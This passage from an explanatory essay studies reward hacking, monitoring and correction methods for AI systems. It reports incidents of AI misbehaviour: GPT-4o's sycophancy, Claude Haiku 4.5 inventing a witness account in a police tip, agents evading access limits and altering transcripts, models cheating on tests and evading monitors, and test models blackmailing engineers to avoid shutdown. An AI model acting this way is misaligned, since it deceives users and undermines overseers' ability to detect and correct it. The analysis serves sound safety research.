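Developers can instead have experts check a sample of delivered answers. Suppose 1% of the citation assistant's answers have been exploits for a long time, and the rate rises to 2% when nurses start using it. In 1,000 randomly chosen answers, developers should expect about 10 exploits at the old rate and 20 at the new one. If they raise the alarm at 16 exploits, they have about a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 85% chance of noticing the increase. With only 100 answers, they would need to set the threshold at four exploits to keep false alarms below 5%, and would notice the increase just 14% of the time.

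For an old rate p₀ and a new rate p₁, the number of answers needed for roughly the same reliability is

n = [1.64 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.04 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

This gives about 950 answers for a rise from 1% to 2%, and about 9,700 for a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, provided developers already know the old rate. If they have to estimate it, the rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,100 answers from before the change and as many from after it. Mistakes by the experts also raise the number needed. If they wrongly call 1% of good answers exploits, the 950 becomes about 1,700.

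At 50 answers a day, the experts would need 20 days to check 1,000. In that time, a service that gives 100,000 answers a day would deliver about 20,000 more exploits.

Developers can detect the change much more reliably by checking answers to novel prompts. Suppose a fifth of prompts are novel and the whole increase comes from them, raising their exploit rate from 1% to 6%. If developers checked 80 answers to novel prompts and treated three or more exploits as a warning, they would notice the change about 87% of the time. This requires recognising which prompts are novel, which is also hard. A run-time evaluator's scores can help choose answers to check, but a sample of only low-scored answers would miss the bad answers that the evaluator confidently scored high.

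### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An exploit can get through every test a developer runs before release, as happened at OpenAI. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably encouraged sycophancy. The model's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though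 OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

Before release, the offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. It chose the favourable numbers over a few testers' impressions and released the update.

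The user trial had a more basic weakness. Along with users' preferences and patterns of use, it measured the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had supplied the new reward signal. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in a trial too, so the trial shared the training-time evaluator's error. OpenAI wrote in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

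The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. At the time, OpenAI counted 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

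Developers therefore noticed this failure faster in use than in training, even though in training they had every attempt and its score. But the failure was conspicuous and affected ordinary conversations, so many people saw it at once.

### Records that nobody had read

Rarer failures can take much longer to notice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around access restrictions and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. The company judged the real-world impact minimal.

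In one case, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page about an unsolved murder had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

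The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in their own records, marked as spam. Both organisations had a record of the exploit all along, but neither had read it. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

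Until that summer, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most, an automated system reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Reviewing a tenth of the transcripts would miss a single bad one nine times out of ten. Even a search for a known problem can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access to real computer systems, which found three incidents. The company had overlooked a set of transcripts, and in August it found a fourth incident, from January, in them.

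Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed more closely, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious. Such a search is possible only because the company had kept the records, and it can find only what someone has decided to look for.

Policies may interfere with the records too. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. The alterations it found were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. A run-time monitor might have made the investigation unnecessary. Henry quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its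 current monitor of models' written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

### Monitors that read internal activity

Written reasoning may become less useful for spotting failures. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute sees a similar trend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

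Developers can instead read a model's internal activations. Lindsey describes progress on tools that translate this activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them in production. These tools might reveal an aim that a model acts on but never writes down, which would show developers something of the habit behind an exploit. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence, and a complete account of how a model works has been hard to obtain.

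*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal activity, gives an example of what such monitors can detect. Goodfire compared average activations on simple code examples and found a pattern associated with cheating. It then built probes that caught cheats that monitors of written reasoning had missed, including in settings unlike the probes' training examples. On three benchmarks, it measured cheating in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models. These figures cover more than successful attempts to fool an evaluator, because Goodfire's examples of cheating include copying remembered solutions and reasoning about hidden tests.

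A monitor of this kind is itself a run-time evaluator, so it is as exposed to unfamiliar inputs as any other. It also depends on the policy representing its own behavior as cheating. The citation assistant may have learned only that good answers contain many references, in which case a probe for deception could read its activations correctly and find nothing. If developers use the monitor's verdicts as rewards, the policy may learn to evade it. To avoid encouraging this, Anthropic modified the classifier it uses during training.

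### Whether training failures are easier to see

Exploits learned in training tend to be easier for developers to see than run-time errors. Before release, developers have every attempt the model made on prompts they chose, and they can study those attempts for weeks while no user is exposed. Anthropic removed the notes to imaginary reviewers this way. A run-time evaluator makes its mistakes on inputs that nobody has seen, often while a user is waiting, and if it is confidently wrong, the log records a successful answer.

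The training record covers only training prompts, but these failures happen on other prompts. Once the trained assistant is in use, its answer to a nurse arrives without a score or any rejected drafts to compare it with. Developers could run the old reward model over the stored answers, but the assistant learned to pile up citations by training on that model's scores, so the model would rate those answers highly. The run-time system at least keeps the rejected drafts. If 15 drafts recommend one dose and the chosen draft recommends another, developers can find the conflict by comparing them, even though the evaluator assigned high confidence to its choice.

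The claim therefore holds for known exploits before release, but not for much of what happens afterwards. Developers can inspect a run-time evaluator's bias more easily than a trained policy's habit, but they can't see the effect on users of either system without complaints or expert checks. Complaints exposed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but they are unlikely to expose a rise in unsupported medical references from 1% to 2%. Users who don't open the cited pages may rate those answers highly, as voters in Search Arena often did.

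## How each failure can be corrected

Suppose developers discover that the citation assistant has been citing pages that don't support its advice on medicines. They need to stop those answers quickly and then remove the cause, which may take much longer. Correcting a behavior learned in training requires changing the policy's weights, whereas developers can change a run-time evaluator without touching the policy. The speeds below are rough estimates.

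| Correction | Speed | What it reaches | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the policy | Hours to days | Every answer from that version | Its improvements go too |
| Fix the reward and retrain | Weeks or more | Whatever the new reward measures | New exploits |
| Penalise detected cases | Weeks or more | Exploits a detector recognises | Noisier training |
| Delete the learned habit | Minutes, if prepared before training | Exploits stored in the deleted part | Some loss of skill |
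| Change a gate's threshold | Minutes | Answers that score near the threshold | More good answers withheld |
| Retrain the gate's classifier | Days to months | Inputs like the new examples | Possible new errors on old inputs |
| Add a second evaluator | Days to weeks | Errors the first doesn't share | Cost and false alarms |
| Send cases to a person | Hours, if staff are available | Cases the system selects | Delay and labour |

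None of these corrections undoes harm that has already happened, such as a wrong dose that a nurse has already given. In the earlier example, a service delivered 1,000 extra exploits a day, and users had received 20,000 before experts noticed. They would receive about 40 more during a successful threshold change that takes an hour, and 30,000 more during a month of retraining. But if developers can restore an older policy within a day, the trained system delivers only 1,000 more. Slow retraining therefore does most of its damage when developers have no good earlier version to restore.

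### Withdrawing and retraining a policy

OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day. Restoring an earlier version works only if that version lacks the habit, and if developers have used the same reward model for several versions, all of them may have learned it. Developers who have published a policy's weights can't recall the copies. The policy's answers may also have become training data for other models. In the number game, training on solutions of which only 1.2% were cheats was enough to make some models start cheating.

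The next step is to fix the reward, which in programming often means repairing the training tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training teams of agents, describes 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks during a single run. The developers had audited the tasks beforehand, but found many problems only when increasingly capable agents worked on them. Some tasks gave away the answer, and in one public set, 982 tasks lacked a program they needed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes looking for such faults by comparing groups of attempts, for instance to find nearly identical programs that had received different grades.

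With a reward model, the fault is harder to isolate. *IR³* (2026) proposes splitting an estimate of the reward into a clean part and a part that comes from exploits, then fine-tuning the trained policy on

new reward = clean part − η · exploit part

The citation assistant no longer gains from extra references when η is zero, and it loses points for them when η is positive, even on answers where every reference is useful. Another version allows the exploit part up to a ceiling, typically 10 to 20% of its original level, and automatically raises the penalty whenever the policy exceeds it. All of this depends on separating the two parts correctly, which for a nurse's question may be as hard as scoring the answer was.

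In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove that a complete fix is impossible under five assumptions, including that quality has many dimensions and evaluation is finite. Under these assumptions, any optimised agent puts too little effort into the dimensions its evaluation leaves out. Wang and Huang call this "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". This is a good reason to expect another exploit after each repair, but repairs can still help. For example, if developers start scoring whether pages support the claims, the assistant may neglect whether the pages are up to date, which is a smaller fault for most questions.

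Retraining can also fix the reported cases and little else. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied models that sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Training on similar cases improved the models' results on a test using these dilemmas, but not on separate audits. Training them on a quite different task, advising people on ethical dilemmas, reduced the misbehaviour on the test to about zero. A citation assistant retrained on nurses' questions might therefore still pad its legal advice, so developers need to test it on subjects the retraining didn't cover.

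### Penalising detected exploits

Developers can add a detector and lower the reward for whatever it flags, instead of rebuilding the reward. In Beam's training, a second AI judge examined programs that had passed their tests, and those it classified as successful cheats received no reward.

How well this works depends on the task. Suppose a cheat always passes the tests and earns 1 unless the judge catches it, which happens with probability d. An honest attempt succeeds with probability h. Cheating then earns more on average whenever

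1 − d > h

If the policy can solve a problem honestly 60% of the time, the judge has to catch more than 40% of cheats for honesty to earn more reward on average than cheating. That threshold rises to 90% when the policy can solve the problem only 10% of the time. Developers therefore need their best detector on the hardest problems, where their own checks are probably weakest.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, applies the same kind of reasoning to agents that earn rewards for completing a mission and penalties when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If a violation brings in an extra reward b and the penalty is P, it pays on average when

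b > d · P

Baum argues that training can then favour an agent that treats safety rules as obstacles instead of as evidence of what its developers want. Training can also favour motivated reasoning, even if the reward never scores the reasoning. Separate alignment training may not be enough, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to respect the rules in only one. On this argument, further training can make the agent less safe, and a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive.

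The argument is about which behaviour earns the most reward, but the newest models' low cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests suggest that training doesn't always produce that behaviour. The incentive is still a good reason not to rely on a penalty alone, since penalties can leave undetected exploits in place.

A larger penalty makes up for a low detection rate only at a price. *PROVE* (2026) studies a game in which agents accept or reject each other's work and earn 10 points for a correct verdict. Consider an agent with no evidence about a piece of work that is right with probability p. If accepting wrong work costs λ points, the agent's expected rewards are

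accept: 10p − λ(1 − p)

reject: 10(1 − p)

An agent earns more reward by accepting work without evidence until λ, the penalty for a wrong verdict, exceeds 10(2p − 1)/(1 − p), where p is the share of work that is right. When 90% of the work is right, that threshold is 80 points. At that penalty, an agent that always accepts gains 10 points 90% of the time and loses 80 points the other 10%. The standard deviation of its reward is 27 points, compared with 3 if wrong verdicts earned nothing, so training has to detect a small difference in average reward amid nine times as much noise. The right λ also changes as p changes during training. In the game, λ had to exceed about 11.

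*PROVE* instead rewards agents for following the evidence, so rejecting unsupported work is the best choice at every p. The citation assistant could similarly be rewarded for opening and checking its sources. Developers would again face the problem of specifying what they want, but a procedure is often easier to check than a conclusion.

### Deleting the part that learned the exploit

A penalty gives the policy a reason to avoid detection as well as a reason to behave. *Gradient Routing*, a 2024 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes letting a model learn an unwanted behaviour while controlling where in the network it does so. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, apply this idea to exploits. Their method, GRAFT, has six steps:

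1. Developers freeze the policy's weights and add two small sets of new neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to delete later. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the two sets together add about 0.7% to the parameters.
2. With both sets switched on, the policy attempts the training tasks, and the flawed reward scores its attempts as usual.
3. A monitor flags the attempts it recognises as exploits, without changing their rewards.
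4. Unflagged attempts update both sets of neurons. Flagged attempts update only the removable set, at double strength.
5. Meanwhile, the policy also practises on separate tasks that offer no exploits, with the removable set switched off, so that it learns to work without it.
6. After training, developers delete the removable set.

A flagged attempt would normally strengthen both sets, so doubling the update to one of them keeps the total effect about the same. Without the doubling, the policy would learn detected exploits more slowly than undetected ones, so the monitor would act as a penalty.

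GRAFT also compares each attempt with the average score of the unflagged attempts, rather than the average of all attempts. Suppose four attempts at a problem score 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the monitor flags one of the successes as a cheat. If the average of all four were used, the three unflagged attempts would get values of +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so the neurons that developers keep would mostly learn what to avoid. The average of the unflagged attempts is one third, so their values become +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, which add up to zero.

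Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B in the number game that Khalifa and colleagues designed. The monitor detected one kind of cheat and missed every other. Ward and colleagues then gave the trained policies programming problems from HumanEval and LeetCode, in a format similar to the game's. The table shows how often each policy cheated.

| Training | Number game | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
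| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| No correction | Most attempts | 29% | 63% |
| Penalty for flagged cheats | 26% | 7% | 39% |
| GRAFT, but all attempts update both sets | 22% | 3% | 25% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% | 1.2% | 9.9% |

With GRAFT, the policy cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training, but deleting the removable neurons brought the rate below its starting level. On a version of the game where cheating was impossible, the policy also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before reinforcement learning. Its low cheating rate on LeetCode may be partly due to the separate practice tasks, which were honest LeetCode problems, but those tasks can't explain the HumanEval result.

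Khalifa and colleagues found that penalties reduced cheating on other programming tasks, but here the penalised policy cheated several times as often as the original. The detector most likely explains the difference, because the earlier penalties relied on knowing whether an attempt was really a cheat.

Deleting the neurons also removed exploits that the monitor couldn't detect. In the number game, these exploits rarely appeared, probably because the policy was already earning full reward from the kind the monitor flagged. In some of the six toy tasks, the policy produced unflagged exploits throughout training, and deletion still removed them. Ward and colleagues suggest that the removable neurons had already learned most of what those exploits needed, but they consider their evidence for this weak.

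The researchers also tried a version without reinforcement learning on a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Half of its training examples were cheats, and they labelled a fifth of those. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat on 99 programming tasks, it never did, while a model trained only on honest examples cheated about 30% of the time. Without that prompt, most methods gave cheating rates below 5%, so GRAFT had no clear advantage. The researchers trained only one model per method.

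The models were small by current standards, and the monitors were simple rules with simple blind spots. Ward and colleagues didn't test AI judges, whose mistakes are less regular. They chose tasks on which penalties fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. On one toy task, when they swapped the kinds of exploit that the monitor could and couldn't recognise, the policy still cheated about 60% of the time after deletion. GRAFT can also fail if the policy cheats on every attempt, because training then has no honest successes to reinforce. When half the prompts in the number game offered no way to cheat, inoculation prompting, which needs no extra neurons, did just as well.

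Deleting the neurons is quick, but developers have to add them before training, so GRAFT can't repair a policy that is already in use. The deletion can also remove useful skills stored there, and on many tasks the policy did worse than a penalised one. Anthropic has tested a related method, GRAM, which confines dangerous knowledge to removable compartments, but it hasn't applied GRAM to any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

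### Repairing a run-time evaluator

The simplest way to correct a gate is to change its threshold. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 answers are exploits, and the gate catches 80% of them while withholding 5% of good answers. If developers tighten it to catch 90% of exploits, and it then withholds 15% of good answers, users receive 150 exploits instead of 300, but the gate withholds 850 more good answers, nearly six for each extra exploit it stops. If only 100 of the 10,000 answers are exploits, the same change stops 10 more exploits and withholds 990 more good answers, or 99 for each extra exploit. A strict threshold is therefore a reasonable emergency measure mainly when exploits are common.

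When the evaluator confidently scores an exploit as good, a new threshold doesn't help. Developers have to retrain the classifier on labelled examples of the failure, then check that it still works on the inputs it handled before. This can take a long time. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which he said were not yet good enough for more capable models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

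The pause is separate from Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

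Better misuse classifiers wouldn't catch padded citations, but in the release pause Anthropic clearly treated a run-time evaluator as something to repair before release. It had to, because adjusting a filter after each failure is a poor plan when one failure could be a serious cyberattack. The pause also qualifies the idea that run-time evaluators are easy to fix, since Anthropic could work on its classifiers without retraining the models but still had to delay their release.

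Adding a second evaluator is often faster than retraining the first. If each evaluator independently misses 20% of exploits, only 4% get past both. The pair also withholds more good answers than either would alone, 9.75% if each independently withholds 5%. Where agents work together, the system must also hide a blocked answer from the other agents. Vaid found that in networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

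Sending cases to a person is the most flexible correction and the hardest to scale. If the citation service sends 2% of its 100,000 daily answers to reviewers and each takes three minutes to check, that makes 100 hours of work a day, enough for more than 12 people working full time. Three minutes may not be long enough to read the sources. An evaluator that is confidently wrong also won't send its mistakes for review.

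Developers can make all four changes without retraining the policy, but they usually learn which change to make from a failure. That is tolerable if the failure is an answer they can correct the next day, but no later change to a filter could have recalled the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police. For agents that submit forms, delete files or send money, it is more useful to have a gate or a person check each action before it happens, even though this slows down every harmless action of the same kind.

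### When a gate catches a trained-in exploit

A run-time evaluator can also protect users from a policy's learned habit while developers work on a better repair. Suppose the citation assistant gives exploit answers to 15% of nurses' questions. If a gate catches 80% of these answers, 3% of questions still get one. But if the gate overrates the same answers as the training evaluator did and catches only 10% of them, 13.5% of questions still get one.

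The same gate can produce both results. Let s be the share of the policy's exploits that fall in a blind spot common to both evaluators, and suppose the gate catches 80% of the rest. Its overall catch rate is

0.8 × (1 − s)

This is 80% if s is zero and 10% if s is seven-eighths. Training tends to raise s, because it favours the exploits that the training evaluator overrates. If s is 30% for the starting policy, the gate catches 56% of that policy's exploits. The gate may catch a much smaller share after training, even though neither the gate nor the questions have changed.

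In an extreme case from Ward and colleagues' experiment, the monitor could recognise about 43% of Qwen3-8B's cheats before reinforcement learning. After training with the penalty, the policy cheated in about 26% of attempts, and the monitor recognised none of those cheats. The same monitor would have let them all through if it had been installed as a gate. Developers who judged the policies by the measures available to them would have picked the penalised one as the best alternative to GRAFT.

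Without any correction, the policy mostly used the kind of cheat that the monitor recognised, so a gate would have stopped most of its cheating. The policy still wouldn't have been useful, since most of its answers were cheats and it had become much worse at solving problems honestly. But the contrast is a strong argument for keeping at least one evaluator out of the reward. Developers give up some control over training, but they keep an evaluator that the policy hasn't learned to satisfy.

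A different reward model may be enough to correct the failure if its errors are different. Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, found that reward models which performed similarly on familiar data could give very different scores to a policy's outputs. Policies trained on these reward models differed as a result. Even the random seed for a reward model's pretraining, which sets arbitrary details such as its initial weights, strongly influenced the resulting policy. Best-of-n made the problem worse, because it favoured outputs on which the reward models were more likely to disagree.

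Such disagreement is useful to a gate, because an exploit that one reward model overrates may get a low score from another. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a simple ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, can help. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between models and leaves the shared ones as they were. If each of k models has error variance s² (s is now the size of the errors, as in the best-of-n example), and the correlation between two models' errors is ρ, the average score has error variance

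s² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

In the earlier example with 16 drafts and s = 2, one evaluator raised true quality by 0.79. Five evaluators with unrelated errors would raise it by 1.32. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5, five would raise it by 0.96, and no number of evaluators could raise it by more than 1.02. If the errors are identical, five evaluators are no better than one.

Changing the random seed doesn't correct errors in the data, so five reward models trained on the same votes would probably all overrate the padded answer. Using people as the second check has the same weakness if they, like the original voters, judge an answer by how well supported it looks.

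Evaluators are less likely to share an error if they use different evidence. *Truthgate* (2026) points out that coding benchmarks often run their tests on the files an agent leaves behind, which the agent controls, and proposes checking the agent's work against a record it can't edit. Beam's developers likewise graded each program in a different environment from the one where the policy had worked. The citation assistant could use a verifier that fetches each cited page itself and compares it with the claim, without seeing how confident the answer sounds or how many other references it has.
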